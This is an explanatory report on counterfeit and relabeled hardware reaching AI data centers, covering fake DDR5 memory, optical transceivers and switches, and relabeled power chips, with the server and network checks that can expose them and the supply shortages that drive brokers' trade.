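On May 10, 2026, a Japanese X user called TAKI posted photographs of a 16-gigabyte laptop module with a Samsung label and chips marked SK hynix. TAKI cut open one of the chips and found only plastic or fiberglass, Thubron reported in *Fake DDR5 sticks with dummy plastic chips are the latest RAM scam*. Sellers on Yahoo Auctions in Japan listed similar modules, at least one of them as untested "junk" that the buyer could not return. PC Gamer's *We're starting to get convincing counterfeit DDR5 modules* reported that one seller got just over 12,000 yen (about $76) for nine modules. That is about $8 each, a price low enough to make an experienced buyer suspicious.

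A more careful forgery appeared in August. Another X user bought a 32-gigabyte Kingston Fury desktop module secondhand, again without any guarantee, and removed its metal cover. The chips had Micron's code for a real DDR5 chip, but their solder contacts were in the wrong places. 3DM's *内存造假新套路！使用DDR4颗粒伪装DDR5* (2026) reported that the forger had sanded down chips from the previous generation, DDR4, and etched new markings with a laser. The buyer then measured the power and ground pins and found that they matched DDR3, which is older still, according to King of Computer Media's *Be careful not to get scammed! Fake DDR5 memory is rampant* (2026). The DDR4 account kept circulating, for example in Hardware Compass' *DDR4-es chipekkel hamisítottak DDR5-ös memóriát* (2026), which also reported that the module did not work.

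There is less evidence about the copies of modules from G.Skill and V-Color, two brands of fast desktop memory. At the Computex trade show in June, a V-Color spokesperson said customers had seen cheaper copies in China with seemingly identical circuit boards and metal covers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Counterfeit G.Skill and V-Color DDR5 modules hit Chinese marketplaces, impacting company sales*. V-Color had lost some sales to the copies but had never examined one, so it didn't know which chips they contained. It had also received no returns of the copies, so they might work, perhaps with secondhand chips. That would make them more like a fake that could get into a server.

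Simple swaps have reached large retailers. In December 2025, an Amazon customer opened a DDR5 kit and found DDR2 modules glued to metal weights. Another customer bought from Amazon itself and received DDR4 modules under DDR5 covers, apparently because an earlier customer had returned them in the original packaging. A server parts distributor that accepts returns could have the same problem unless it tests returned modules before restocking them.

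All these fakes were consumer products. A desktop DDR5 module doesn't fit an RDIMM slot, so a technician could not install one in most servers by mistake. No case of a fake RDIMM seems to be documented in English or Chinese. The closest is a forum post, *DL380 Gen10 ram map out* (HydroMoon, 2024), about 12 SK hynix server modules that a Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) server rejected. They had HP stickers but failed the server's authenticity check. The reply on HPE's forum attributed the problem to using the wrong part, because the part number belonged to an earlier generation of servers.

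The lack of data center cases may partly reflect a lack of reporting, since a data center that received strange modules would probably return them quietly, whereas hobbyists post photographs of theirs. HPE's *Validate* gives a general warning that fraudsters sell parts as new HPE products, often packaged as spares, but the warning doesn't describe any fake memory. HPE also puts security labels on its memory modules.

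A forger could make an RDIMM without owning a chip factory. The Shenzhen company Powev builds 64-gigabyte DDR5 RDIMMs from chips it buys elsewhere and sells them under its SINKER brand, according to Borecraft's *Chinese DRAM maker enters DDR5 mass production*. Powev's business is normal and legal, but someone with similar equipment could fit used chips to a new board and add another company's label.

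### Which memory a counterfeiter can reach

A cluster's memory falls into three groups, according to how it gets into the machine.

| Memory | Who chooses the supplier | How a counterfeit could get in |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory sealed in the accelerator package | The accelerator's maker | Practically only through the memory maker or the packaging plant |
| Memory that the server maker solders or mounts beside the processor, as in Nvidia's Grace and Vera racks | Usually Nvidia or the server maker | Through the maker's own suppliers, or during a later repair |
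| RDIMMs in host, storage and management servers | The server maker, or the operator when it adds memory | Through any broker or dealer that either of them uses |

High-bandwidth memory, the kind that matters most to a training run, is the hardest to fake. The small memory modules beside a Vera processor are easier to remove, but they are a new design with few other uses, so brokers probably don't have many.

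RDIMMs are common and easy to resell. A server with eight GPUs often has 32 of them, so a 10,000-GPU cluster of these servers would contain 40,000. A cluster built from Nvidia's newest racks needs far fewer, mainly for the servers that manage it and store its data.

### What a server would do with each fake

Nobody has published a test of these fakes in a server, and most of the known ones wouldn't fit in one. But a forger could use the same tricks on an RDIMM, and the way servers start up and check their memory gives a good idea of what would happen.

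| Chips on the module | At start-up | In a stress test | In service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic | Fail | Not reached | Not reached |
| DDR3 or DDR4 marked as DDR5 | Fail | Not reached | Not reached |
| Genuine, but with less capacity than labeled | May pass | Fail if the test covers all the claimed memory | Lost data or crashes |
| Genuine, but slower than labeled | May pass | Often produce errors at the labeled speed | Errors, especially when hot |
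| Genuine, but worn or low-grade | Usually pass | Often pass | Corrected errors, and sometimes a crash |
| Genuine, used and healthy | Pass | Pass | Work normally, but may fail sooner than new ones |

When a server starts, its firmware reads a small identity chip on each module and uses the stored maker, serial number, capacity and speed to set up the memory. A forger can copy all of this data from a real module, so a correct entry is weak evidence that the module is genuine. The firmware probably couldn't read any identity data from the plastic fake, because DDR5 modules need a power-management chip to supply the other chips, and the forger had replaced it with a few crooked components, according to heise's *Useless RAM with fake chips in circulation*.

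The server's processor then writes test patterns to the memory chips, reads them back and adjusts the timing and voltage until the patterns match. This step is called memory training and is unrelated to training an AI model. DDR3 and DDR4 chips use different voltages and commands from DDR5, so the re-etched chips would fail this step even if the identity chip were perfect.

A server may still start with a failed memory module, because the firmware can "map out" the module, or ignore it and use the remaining memory. An operator who only checks that each server starts could miss this, so the acceptance test should compare the amount of working memory with the invoice. Genuine memory can fail in the same way. H3C's *Advisory* (2026), a copy of an HPE notice, describes mapped-out memory on servers with certain AMD processors and doesn't mention counterfeits.

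Stress tests catch chips that work but don't match their label. If a module is labeled 64 gigabytes but holds 32, a test that writes 64 gigabytes and reads them back will find missing or overwritten data. Chips sold above their real speed tend to produce errors when the server runs them at the labeled speed. A forger could avoid those errors by storing the true, lower speed in the identity chip and lying only on the label. But HPE notes that one slow module makes all the memory in a server run at that module's speed, so comparing the server's memory speed with that of identical servers should expose the fake.

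Error-correction logs become more useful once the server is in service. Server memory stores extra bits that let the processor correct small errors and detect most larger ones. Cisco (2022) reported that a slight fault in a supplier's manufacturing process in the second half of 2020 had left some genuine modules defective. Most of the affected modules produced a steady stream of errors that the server could correct. Some might eventually produce an error it couldn't correct, which would restart the server without warning and could interrupt a training run.

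The chips in Cisco's modules came from an established supplier and had presumably passed that supplier's tests, so a forger's low-grade chips could probably pass an operator's tests. Cisco warned that some reliability features can hide the number of corrected errors, and it advised customers to look up serial numbers instead of relying on error counts. That check only works when the maker knows which modules are bad, and nobody has a list of the bad modules a forger assembled.

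The default settings can make errors harder to see. In HPE's recent servers, the firmware monitors corrected errors and reports them only when the customer needs to act, so the operating system never logs the rest. HPE recommends this setting because occasional corrected errors are normal. It probably prevents many needless repairs, but an operator that has just bought memory from a broker might prefer to see every error for the first few months, which the other setting allows.

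HPE servers also check whether memory is genuine "SmartMemory", HPE's own brand. If a module fails the check, the server reports the failure and turns off some extra features, but it can still use the module. In the forum thread *Could not be authenticated as genuine HP SmartMemory* (2018), a technician described adding 96 gigabytes to a customer's server. The memory worked normally but failed the check, although the technician was sure it came from HP. An HPE employee suggested that it might be old or meant for an earlier server. A failed check is therefore worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that a module is fake.

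Passing the check doesn't prove a module is genuine either. If the check relies on data in the identity chip, as seems likely, a forger could replace the memory chips on a genuine module without affecting the result. HPE's phone app can check the number on a module's security label, but HPE leaves full authentication to its own specialists. Hyperscalers' custom servers don't have HPE's check, so these companies need their own records of which modules they bought.

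None of these checks can reliably distinguish a healthy used module from a new one. Unlike the used Seagate drives, a memory module has no counter for hours of operation. The buyer may not lose much, because DRAM wears slowly and doesn't keep a previous owner's data for long after the power goes off. Chips taken from an old board and soldered to a new one are riskier, because the heat can damage them and a poor solder joint may fail months later.

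### Who ends up buying from brokers

A hyperscaler with a supply contract rarely needs a broker. According to MegaObzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти*, North American cloud companies signed multi-year agreements and then ordered even more RDIMMs in the third quarter of 2026. Price limits in long-term contracts covered almost half of the memory purchased, and a broker would have trouble matching those prices.

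Hyperscalers still have a strong reason to save money on memory. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage will account for 47% of hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. But a company that spends this much can also afford to send staff to inspect a supplier's factory.

Suppose, by contrast, that a small operator is opening 50 servers with eight GPUs and 32 memory modules each, and its supplier delivers only 1,500 of the 1,600 modules. Three servers have no memory. If they contain B300 GPUs, the operator loses about $4,100 a day at late-November rental prices in the US. It could run some of the servers with less memory, or wait several months for the remaining modules. It will be tempted to buy from a broker who can deliver the missing 100 within days, even at twice the normal price.

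There are no public figures on how many neoclouds have done this. The best evidence about buyers without a secure supply comes from makers of phones and laptops. "If you don't have allocation, you're out of the game anyhow," Raymond van Eck, the chief executive of the Dutch phone maker Fairphone, said in September. The American laptop maker Framework can't afford a stockpile, so it places non-cancellable orders without knowing the final price, the delivery date or even the quantity, CNA reported.

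Jolla, a small Finnish phone maker, now stress-tests samples from every batch of memory to check that the chips are new rather than refurbished. It hasn't said whether it has found any bad ones. Such tests work best when a whole batch is bad. If only one chip in 20 were refurbished, a random sample of 10 would include one about 40% of the time, and the test would catch it only if it behaved differently from a new chip. A server operator can test every module, because the server has to start up with all of them anyway.

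Phone makers are an imperfect comparison because memory can make up almost 60% of the cost of parts in a $400 phone, while a company installing half-million-dollar GPU servers can often outbid phone makers for memory. Small companies don't always lose supply, either. In *Defying RAMageddon with the new Fairphone* (van Eck, 2026), Fairphone credits long relationships with its suppliers for a new phone with more memory, though the article is also an advertisement for the phone.

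The legal trade in used chips may also grow. Several phone makers are reportedly considering refurbished memory, according to TweakPC's *Speicherkrise zwingt Smartphone-Hersteller zu gebrauchten RAM-Chips* (2026). That would give more companies a reason to recover chips from old devices, and some could sell used server chips as new. Legitimate alternatives may also become scarcer. Independent module makers, which buy chips and assemble them into modules under their own brands, face tighter supplies in 2027 as memory makers commit more output to long-term contracts, according to Han's *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (2026).

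## Optical modules and network switches

Optical modules, like memory, are scarce, so a small operator may have to buy them from a broker. A seller can also easily misrepresent a module by rewriting the name and serial number stored in it. A bad module is much more likely to slow a training run than to leak data from it. The fast switches that link GPUs are very hard to copy, but forgers have sold fakes of more ordinary switches for years.

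### How many modules a cluster needs

An optical module, or transceiver, is a small plug that fits into a port on a switch or network card. Inside, a signal processor cleans up the outgoing electrical signal and a laser turns it into light. A detector turns incoming light back into a faint current, which an amplifier boosts. A microcontroller controls the laser and communicates with the switch. According to ChinaTalk's *China, the FCC, and the Logic of Transceivers*, a module draws about 100 times as much power as a one-meter copper cable, so builders mostly use copper within racks and fiber between them.

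The number of modules depends on the network's layout. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow et al., 2026) describes the networks that OpenAI and Microsoft use for their largest training runs. These networks have two tiers of switches. If every GPU can send data at full speed at once, each needs the equivalent of one link to the first tier and one link between the first tier and the second. Each link has a module at both ends, so each GPU needs four modules. A third tier would raise the total to six, which fits the paper's estimate that two tiers need two-thirds of the optics of three.

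A two-tier cluster of 100,000 GPUs would therefore need about 400,000 modules that match the speed of its network cards. Copper cables on the shortest links would lower that number, and a separate storage network would raise it.

### Who makes them, and how short the supply is

Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) estimates that the Chinese company Innolight earned about 27% of the revenue from data-center optical modules in 2025. The American company Coherent was second, at about 17%, followed by China's Eoptolink. Vallo, in *optical transceivers at the chokepoint of AI growth and supply chain constraints*, ranks Eoptolink ahead of Coherent. Counterpoint Research estimates that Chinese companies supply nearly two-thirds of all units. TrendForce puts their share of manufacturing capacity at about 56%, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese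 optical transceivers*.

A module's brand is a poor guide to its contents. Innolight and Eoptolink buy signal processors from the American companies Broadcom and Marvell, and lasers from Lumentum, Coherent and Japan's Mitsubishi Electric. Much of their final assembly for American customers takes place in Southeast Asia.

McKinsey's *Opportunities in networking optics* projects that production will fall short of demand by 40% to 60% for 800-gigabit modules through 2027, and by 30% to 40% for the newer 1.6-terabit modules through 2029. Output is still growing quickly. Vallo reports that the industry shipped more than 55 million modules of 400 gigabits or faster in 2025, and forecasts over 10 million 1.6-terabit modules for 2026.

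Lasers are the main bottleneck, because large customers have reportedly reserved production capacity for one important type. Vallo distinguishes between lasers that are available and lasers that have also passed a hyperscaler's reliability tests. A shortage gives sellers a reason to put lasers that failed such tests into modules for less demanding buyers, but there is no public evidence that they have done so for AI clusters.

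As with memory, the largest companies have the best access. The analyst Irina Tsukerman says in *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely* (Schuman, 2026) that hyperscalers can negotiate with manufacturers and approve several suppliers in advance, while regional data centers often depend on distributors.

### Branded, compatible and counterfeit modules

Many genuine modules carry the name of the company that made them. Others carry the brand of a switch maker such as Cisco, which buys them from these companies and usually sells them at a higher price.

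A compatible module comes from a third party that advertises it as working in another company's switch. The seller writes the codes that the switch checks for into the module's memory, sometimes including the switch maker's name, so that the switch will accept it. This is an ordinary trade, and the buyer knows that the switch maker didn't supply the module. The switch maker may refuse to investigate a network fault until the customer has tried one of the switch maker's own modules.

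A counterfeit module carries another company's brand without permission, and the buyer pays for that brand. Its electronics may be identical to those in a compatible module, because a dishonest reseller could buy compatible modules, add forged Cisco labels and sell them as Cisco's.

| Module for a Cisco switch | Name on the label | Name in the memory | Counterfeit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module maker's own brand | Innolight, for example | Innolight | No |
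| Cisco's brand | Cisco | Cisco | No |
| Compatible | The third party | Sometimes Cisco | No, if the seller is open about it |
| Forged | Cisco | Cisco | Yes |

An automatic inventory reads only the memory, so it may list the last three as the same product. The operator needs the invoice and the label to tell them apart, and also the brand owner's help if the forgery is good.

### How a switch identifies a module

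The industry standard for managing fast modules is the *Common Management Interface Specification (CMIS)* (2024) from OIF, an association of network operators and equipment makers. Under the standard, a module stores its maker's name, part number, serial number and date code, and the switch reads them when someone plugs the module in. The switch normally can't change these entries, but the module's maker can, and so can a reseller with the right password and an inexpensive programming device.

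A switch generally accepts the entries in a module's memory because it has no independent record to compare them with. Some switch makers add a code, which their switches check by calculating it from the other entries and a secret. But copying a genuine module's whole memory also copies the code, and some third parties have learned to calculate it. On many switches, an administrator can also turn the check off.

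As with drives, duplicate serial numbers in an operator's inventory can expose copies. If the forger invented a new number for each module, only the brand owner can confirm that it never issued those numbers.

The 2024 version of the standard added an optional cryptographic check:

1. The switch reads the module's certificate and checks that it leads back to a root certificate the switch trusts.
2. The switch creates a random message, calculates a hash of it and sends the hash to the module.
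3. The module signs the hash with its private key, and the switch checks the signature against the certificate.

A forger can copy the certificate but not the key, as long as the module protects the key. This check is weaker than GPU attestation because the signed reply contains no measurement of the firmware, so a genuine module with altered firmware could pass.

It is unclear how many modules and switches support the check. In February 2026, OIF (2026) announced a project to define levels of security for the same interface and make authentication work across companies' products. The project suggests that the 2024 version is not yet in routine use. Wider use could also hurt the trade in compatible modules, since a switch maker could program its switches to trust only its own certificates.

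Even a perfect identity check would miss a used module sold as new. Lasers wear out, and the standard includes an optional reading of the laser's age. Another optional record counts the seconds the module has spent in each temperature range, which add up to its hours of use. But the owner can clear that record, much as sellers reset the logs of used Seagate drives.

### From bit errors to a stalled job

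The first sign of a poor module is usually a rise in bit errors, where a one arrives as a zero or the reverse. Even good links produce errors at these speeds, so the sender adds extra data that lets the receiver repair them. A common code sends 544 symbols for every 514 symbols of data and can repair up to 15 wrong symbols in each block. A link that often needs 12 repairs per block loses no data but has little margin left. If a block has 16 wrong symbols, the receiver can't repair it and the network card has to send the data again.

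If the signal gets worse, the link may drop and return moments later, which engineers call flapping. A dust particle in the light's path can cause this, according to *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026). *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), which promotes an alternative link design, says a module runs for millions of hours on average before it fails outright but only hundreds of thousands before it flaps. If each module flapped once every 400,000 hours, a cluster with 400,000 modules would average one flap an hour. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) assumed a much higher rate of 10 flaps a minute in a network of about 64,000 nodes, as a conservative worst case based on real clusters.

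At either rate, genuine modules cause enough faults that a few bad fakes would not stand out. A large batch might stand out if the operator compared fault rates by supplier.

The harm depends on how quickly the network routes traffic around the fault. GPUs in a training run regularly exchange results, and all of them wait for the slowest exchange. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* simulated the loss of a link between a network card and its first switch in a cluster of 256,000 nodes. The 99th-percentile time for an exchange rose by 53% when the network took 100 milliseconds to adjust, and by 260% when it took 300 milliseconds.

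A longer link interruption can leave the GPUs waiting until the software times out and the whole job crashes. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) reports that link failures, caused by optical modules and network cards, were the most common kind of failure in its authors' experience. Optics may cause a smaller share of failures elsewhere, since Alibaba attributed only 6.7% of its training failures to them, according to *SHIFT* (2025).

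Araujo and colleagues show how much a fault-tolerant network helps. During a training run on 50,000 GPUs, a module on a first-tier switch malfunctioned and its four links, three of which served machines in the job, flapped repeatedly. The run did not crash. Throughput fell by about 25% for a minute and then recovered, because the network cards could send data over their other links. A flapping module on a network card is worse, because in this design it carries all the card's links, so the connections fail. The OpenAI and Microsoft engineers had seen this happen, but rarely.

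Their software finds faults by sending test packets over every link each millisecond. If packets return from the first-tier switch but not from the second-tier switch, the fault lies between the two. The software can also find a link that stays up but loses too many packets, which the network cards can't reliably locate on their own. Operators can combine these tests with the switches' counts of repaired errors and the modules' readings of temperature and laser power.

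None of this reveals where a module came from. A dirty genuine module and a badly made fake can produce the same errors, and the first remedy is often to clean the module or plug it in again. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes network errors that sometimes required technicians to clean or replace a module. If a replacement solves the problem, there is little reason to check whether the old module was fake. A warranty claim might expose a fake, because the brand owner would notice a serial number it had never issued.

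Operators that tolerate faults can also leave poor modules in service. OpenAI and Microsoft keep flapping links between switches running and treat repairs as low priority, because the flapping barely affects the job. This saves technicians' time, but a mediocre batch of modules could go unnoticed for months.

### Fabric switches and management switches

A few companies make the switches that carry traffic between GPUs, known collectively as the fabric. The clusters that Araujo and colleagues tested use Nvidia's Spectrum switches or switches built around Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 chip. Arista, which makes switches and their software, adapted its operating system for the project. Copying one of these switch chips would be as hard as copying a GPU, and an older chip with a new label would fail a simple speed test.

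Management switches, which connect the servers' management controllers, are much simpler and don't need to be fast. With two per rack, as in Nvidia's GB300 design, 100,000 GPUs would need about 2,800. The rack's builder probably supplies most of these, so the risk is greater for replacements and for switches elsewhere in the building. Ordinary switches are widely sold secondhand, and an old model may be good enough.

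These cheap switches are sensitive because someone who controlled one could try to break into every management controller connected to it. The controllers should require a secure login, but SemiAnalysis tested neoclouds and found that some had left such networks open even to other customers. An operator that buys a management switch from a broker should at least reinstall its software from the maker's website and, if the model supports it, check its hardware identity.

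The case of Onur Aksoy, a Florida trader who sold altered Cisco equipment, shows that fakes can reach buyers with strict security rules. The scheme ran from at least 2013 to 2022, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Onur Aksoy (Pro Network)*. ICE's *Leader of Scheme to Traffic in Fraudulent Networking Equipment Sentenced* (2024) says investigators found the devices in classified information systems and in systems supporting F-15 and F-22 fighter jets. The counterfeiters had often added parts to get around Cisco's hardware check, so a fake could pass it. US customs officers seized about 180 shipments, but the suppliers split deliveries into smaller parcels and Aksoy filed false paperwork under another name. He sold through about 25 Amazon and eBay storefronts, among other outlets. A secure organization can end up with a fake if one office or contractor buys from a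 seller like him.

### How dangerous altered firmware could be

Eclypsium, which sells hardware monitoring, warns that counterfeit network equipment may contain altered firmware, old firmware without security fixes, built-in passwords, or hidden remote access. Ordinary security software would probably miss these problems because it doesn't check whether the hardware is genuine. The concern is reasonable for switches, since the fake Cisco switches that F-Secure examined bypassed the check on their startup firmware.

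The argument is much weaker for optical modules. Aman Mahapatra, a strategist at the consulting firm Tribeca Softtech, told Schuman that the near-term espionage risk from Chinese optics now on sale was "thin". A module converts signals and has no operating system that examines traffic, so Mahapatra would spend the money on software suppliers and login security instead. Tsukerman disagreed, noting that modern modules have firmware, memory and a management interface, and someone could tamper with their updates or diagnostic readings.

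Eclypsium and Mahapatra could both be right, since Eclypsium is mainly concerned with counterfeit devices such as routers and switches, and Mahapatra was talking about genuine Chinese modules. ChinaTalk replies directly to Tsukerman, arguing that a compromised module could scramble data but could not read it, store it or send it elsewhere. To infect a switch, the module would have to exploit a bug in the software that reads the module's memory, and nobody has publicly documented such an attack.

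ChinaTalk also argues that hyperscalers encrypt data before it reaches the module, citing Microsoft's statement about traffic in its Azure cloud. This is less reassuring for a training cluster, where operators may leave traffic between GPUs unencrypted for speed. Encryption may also move into the module itself. OIF is preparing a white paper on 1.6-terabit modules that support MACsec, a standard for encrypting network links. A module that encrypts data receives it in readable form, so a spy would still need a way to get the data out but would no longer have to break the encryption.

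Sabotage is easier to imagine. A hidden circuit in the module's controller could wait for a rare event, such as a sudden change in temperature, and then shut off the laser. No such circuit has been publicly reported in a commercial module. The network would probably keep working if one module failed, but thousands of identical modules failing together would stop a training run. Buying modules from several makers would limit the damage.

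### The FCC and Chinese-made modules

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment, adopted rules in July 2026 against certain components from companies on its Covered List of security risks, effective October 13. According to ChinaTalk, the rules cover optical modules, but the list doesn't include the largest Chinese makers of them. The FCC is also considering a larger step that would affect optical modules.

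The larger step would be to ban imports of new Chinese module models. In August, *US drafting ban on Chinese data centre networking devices, says report*, a Reuters story in Business Standard, said the FCC planned to ban all new models and then exempt many non-Chinese suppliers. Officials hoped to publish the ban by the end of the year but could still change or drop it. Microsoft and an industry group have lobbied against it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear*. One compromise under consideration would ban only Chinese modules that reach 3.2 terabits per second, which data centers aren't expected to install before 2029.

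Both measures concern who made a module and where, not whether it is counterfeit. An Innolight module sold under Innolight's name would still be genuine under a ban. But a ban could encourage counterfeiting by worsening the shortage and giving sellers a reason to hide a module's Chinese maker. They could do that by relabeling the module and making a few changes to its memory, and it would work as well as before.

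## Relabeled power chips and the suppliers behind a power supply

A hyperscaler that buys its racks directly can still get counterfeit parts in its power supplies, because it has no contract with most of the companies that make those parts, or with the brokers those companies may use in a shortage. In 2025, Chinese police broke up a ring that sold relabeled chips to other manufacturers, although there is no public evidence that any of the chips ended up in a server. A cluster can easily survive one bad power supply, so the main danger is a bad batch.

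### The Shenzhen case

Police in Shenzhen investigated a chip counterfeiting ring for four months and made at least one arrest, according to Tom's Hardware's *Police bust chip counterfeiting outfit in China*. The ring resurfaced discarded chips, used lasers to remove their markings and relabeled them with the part numbers of better chips. Its shell companies posed as foreign agents and sold the chips as imports from Infineon, Texas Instruments and other Western companies. Tom's Hardware got the story from the South China Morning Post, which credited China's Rule-of-Law Daily.

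The reported targets were carmakers' suppliers and makers of industrial controls. Tom's Hardware also listed graphics cards, motherboards and power supplies, but only because power chips from Infineon and Texas Instruments are common in them. It gives no quantities or part numbers and names no server product. The case is therefore good evidence of how the trade works, but it is not evidence that the trade has affected AI hardware.

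The ring's sales are more worrying for a data center than the sales of plastic memory chips to hobbyists, because the ring's customers were businesses. A manufacturer that unknowingly buys relabeled chips solders them into its power supplies, and its customers then get a genuine product, with a real warranty, that contains a counterfeit part.

### From the rack down to a capacitor

Nvidia's GB300 rack has 48 power supplies, grouped in shelves. Each one converts the building's alternating current into direct current at about 50 volts, which a copper bar carries to the trays. Inside the supply, transistors switch the current on and off thousands of times a second while a controller chip sets the timing. A transformer lowers the voltage, and capacitors smooth the result by storing and releasing charge. More converters in each tray then reduce the voltage to about one volt for the GPUs, using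 many of the same kinds of parts.

| Buyer | What it buys | Usual seller | Does the hyperscaler have a contract with the seller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | Racks | An ODM | Yes |
| ODM | Power supplies or whole shelves | Delta or Lite-On, for example | Sometimes |
| Power supply maker | Controllers, transistors, capacitors and small finished boards | Component makers, distributors or a broker | Rarely |
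| Maker of a small board, such as a fan controller | The same kinds of parts, in smaller quantities | Distributors or a broker | Almost never |

A large power supply maker buys transistors by the million and can usually get them from Infineon or an authorized distributor. The firm that makes its fan-control boards may need only a few thousand, so it has much less influence when parts run short. If its usual distributor has none, a broker may be the only seller who can deliver before the power supply maker's deadline, and the hyperscaler probably doesn't know the board maker exists.

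### Capacitors and power chips in 2026

Supply had already tightened by the winter of 2025–26. Average waits for components had grown within a year from 8–12 weeks to 26–40 weeks, according to ETN's *Toimitusajat pidentyvät, osa tuoteperheistä siirtynyt allokaatioon*. ETN also reported rising demand for capacitors and other simple parts in AI servers, and Panasonic planned to raise prices for one series of capacitors in early 2026. In May, the older production lines that make power-management chips were still short of capacity, according to White Horse Laboratories' *Quality Inspection Report for Electronic Components* (2026), a monthly summary from a commercial test laboratory.

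Most published waiting times cover components in general and are only a rough guide to capacitors. The independent distributor Vyrian claims in *AI Demand Pushes Beyond GPUs as MLCC Supply Tightens* that AI servers have made ceramic capacitors scarce, but Vyrian profits from finding scarce parts. It is more telling that the capacitor maker Yageo Kemet joined a panel on the return of allocation (suppliers rationing parts among customers) and long waits at the University of Maryland's *2026 Counterfeit Parts and Materials Symposium at College Park* (2026).

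In Evertiq's *Electronic components market*, Jacek Małecki, who runs the Polish component supplier Best Supply, gives the example of a buyer trying to replace a part that normally cost about 15 cents. The first replacement would take 45 weeks to arrive. The second was in stock but cost $2.80, which would add almost $264,000 to an order of 100,000. A broker's offer of the original part for 50 cents would look like a bargain.

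Małecki also said that AI companies may suffer less from the shortage than their demand suggests, because a few very large customers reserve factory capacity for years and even help pay for new factories. That leaves less capacity for everyone else. The makers of power supplies for AI racks may benefit from such agreements, but their small suppliers probably don't.

Trade disputes can also cut off cheap parts suddenly. In October 2025, TechInsights' *Will China's Export Controls on Nexperia Spark a New Front* (2025) reported that China had barred the Chinese arm of Nexperia, a Dutch maker of basic transistors and diodes, from exporting certain components. That month, White Horse Laboratories (2025) saw a sharp rise in the number of Nexperia parts customers sent for testing. The export ban seems to explain the rise better than White Horse's own view, which was that buyers wanted parts that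 would fit many designs. Customers who could no longer buy from Nexperia would have had to buy elsewhere and check what they got.

Klaudia Cyzio of HTV Alter Technology, which tests and stores components, said in Evertiq's *HTV Alter Technology's Klaudia Cyzio on component shortages and grey market* (2026) that parts from brokers are often fake or too old to solder properly. She gave no figures, and her company sells protection against both problems.

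### Counts of suspect parts

ERAI, a company that collects reports of suspect components, recorded 748 reports in 2025, according to Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report*. That was 29.1% fewer than the 1,055 in Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report*, which was the highest total since 2015. But the decline was 7.4% without the 248 parts that the US government reported at once in May 2024. Capacitors made up 3.74% of the 2025 total, or about 28 reports.

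Global chip sales rose by more than 25% in 2025, which may give the misleading impression that counterfeiting became rarer. Akhoundov points out that about 35% of that growth came from advanced AI chips, which are hard to fake. Sales are also measured in revenue, which higher prices can raise without adding any chips that someone could counterfeit. The number of counterfeit reports also depends on who sends them. Independent distributors and test laboratories supplied about 80%, while equipment makers supplied less than 1%. A server company that found fake transistors in its power supplies could easily have chosen not to report them.

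More than a third of the parts in the 2025 count were still in production, so avoiding obsolete parts is not enough to keep fakes out of power supplies. ERAI also received its first reports of parts with the names of Supermicro and two makers of power converters, XP Power and SynQor. The report doesn't describe the Supermicro part, and a fake part sold under Supermicro's name is not evidence that the company's servers contain fakes.

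In July 2025, White Horse found 84.7% of samples acceptable and 9.5% unacceptable, and the rest needed more analysis (*Quality Inspection Report for Electronic Components*, 2025). Rectifiers, which convert alternating current to direct current, failed most often. In April 2026, failures were concentrated in power-management parts (*White Horse Lab's Quality Inspection Report for Electronic Components*, 2026). In May 2026, isolated DC/DC converters had one of the highest failure rates.

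These rates overstate how common counterfeits are in the market, because customers pay for tests mainly when they have a reason to doubt a part, such as a purchase from a broker, and a genuine part can fail because it solders badly. If 9.5% of all components were bad, a power supply with several hundred of them would almost never work. The results are more useful as a guide to which parts to test, and they suggest that power parts are worth testing.

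### Overheating, unstable voltage and bad batches

A power transistor has a small electrical resistance even when it is fully on, so current flowing through it produces heat. The heat equals the resistance times the square of the current. At 30 amps, a 2-milliohm transistor gives off 1.8 watts. If a forger relabels a 4-milliohm transistor as a 2-milliohm part, it gives off 3.6 watts in a space designed for half that. The relabeled part may work for months before the heat destroys it or dries out a nearby capacitor.

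A poor capacitor stores less charge than its labeled rating or has too much internal resistance. The voltage then rises and falls more than it should, and the capacitor heats up as it smooths the current. A bad controller chip can let the voltage drift or fail to shut down a faulty supply. Converters in the trays correct small changes in the power that reaches them, but nothing corrects the output of the last converter, which sits beside the GPU. A bad part in that converter is more likely to cause calculation errors or make the machine restart.

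Counterfeits are sometimes found quickly. White Horse Laboratories' *Faulty ICs Threaten Production Quality and Customer Trust* describes an equipment maker that called in the laboratory after several circuit boards malfunctioned during testing. The cause was a counterfeit batch of power switch chips. The maker was lucky, since chips that failed a year later would have been in customers' hands.

Power supplies rarely stop a training run, partly because racks have spare capacity. Suppose any 40 of a rack's 48 supplies can carry the full load. If one fails, each of the others delivers about 2% more power, and the GPUs keep running while a technician replaces the failed supply. The rack would fall short of full load only if eight more supplies failed before the replacement, and the chance of that many healthy supplies failing independently in that time is negligible.

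Power supplies from a bad batch, like used drives from one source, may not fail independently. Thousands of GPUs in a training run tend to start and stop calculating together, so every supply goes through the same swings in demand. After eight have failed, each remaining supply delivers 20% more power than at first and runs hotter, which makes the next failure more likely. Operators may mistake the early failures for chance, because each causes so little trouble. Using supplies from different makers helps, as it does with drives and optical modules, but two makers might have bought the same bad chips.

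### Rules for suppliers' suppliers

The usual starting point is an approved-parts list, which names the acceptable maker and model for each position on a circuit board. A hyperscaler can require one for the power supply as well as for the server. The list also has to name approved sellers, because a list of makers alone would not have stopped the Shenzhen ring, whose chips had the right names printed on them. It should include a tested alternative for each important part, because a manufacturer won't have time to test a replacement once its stock runs out.

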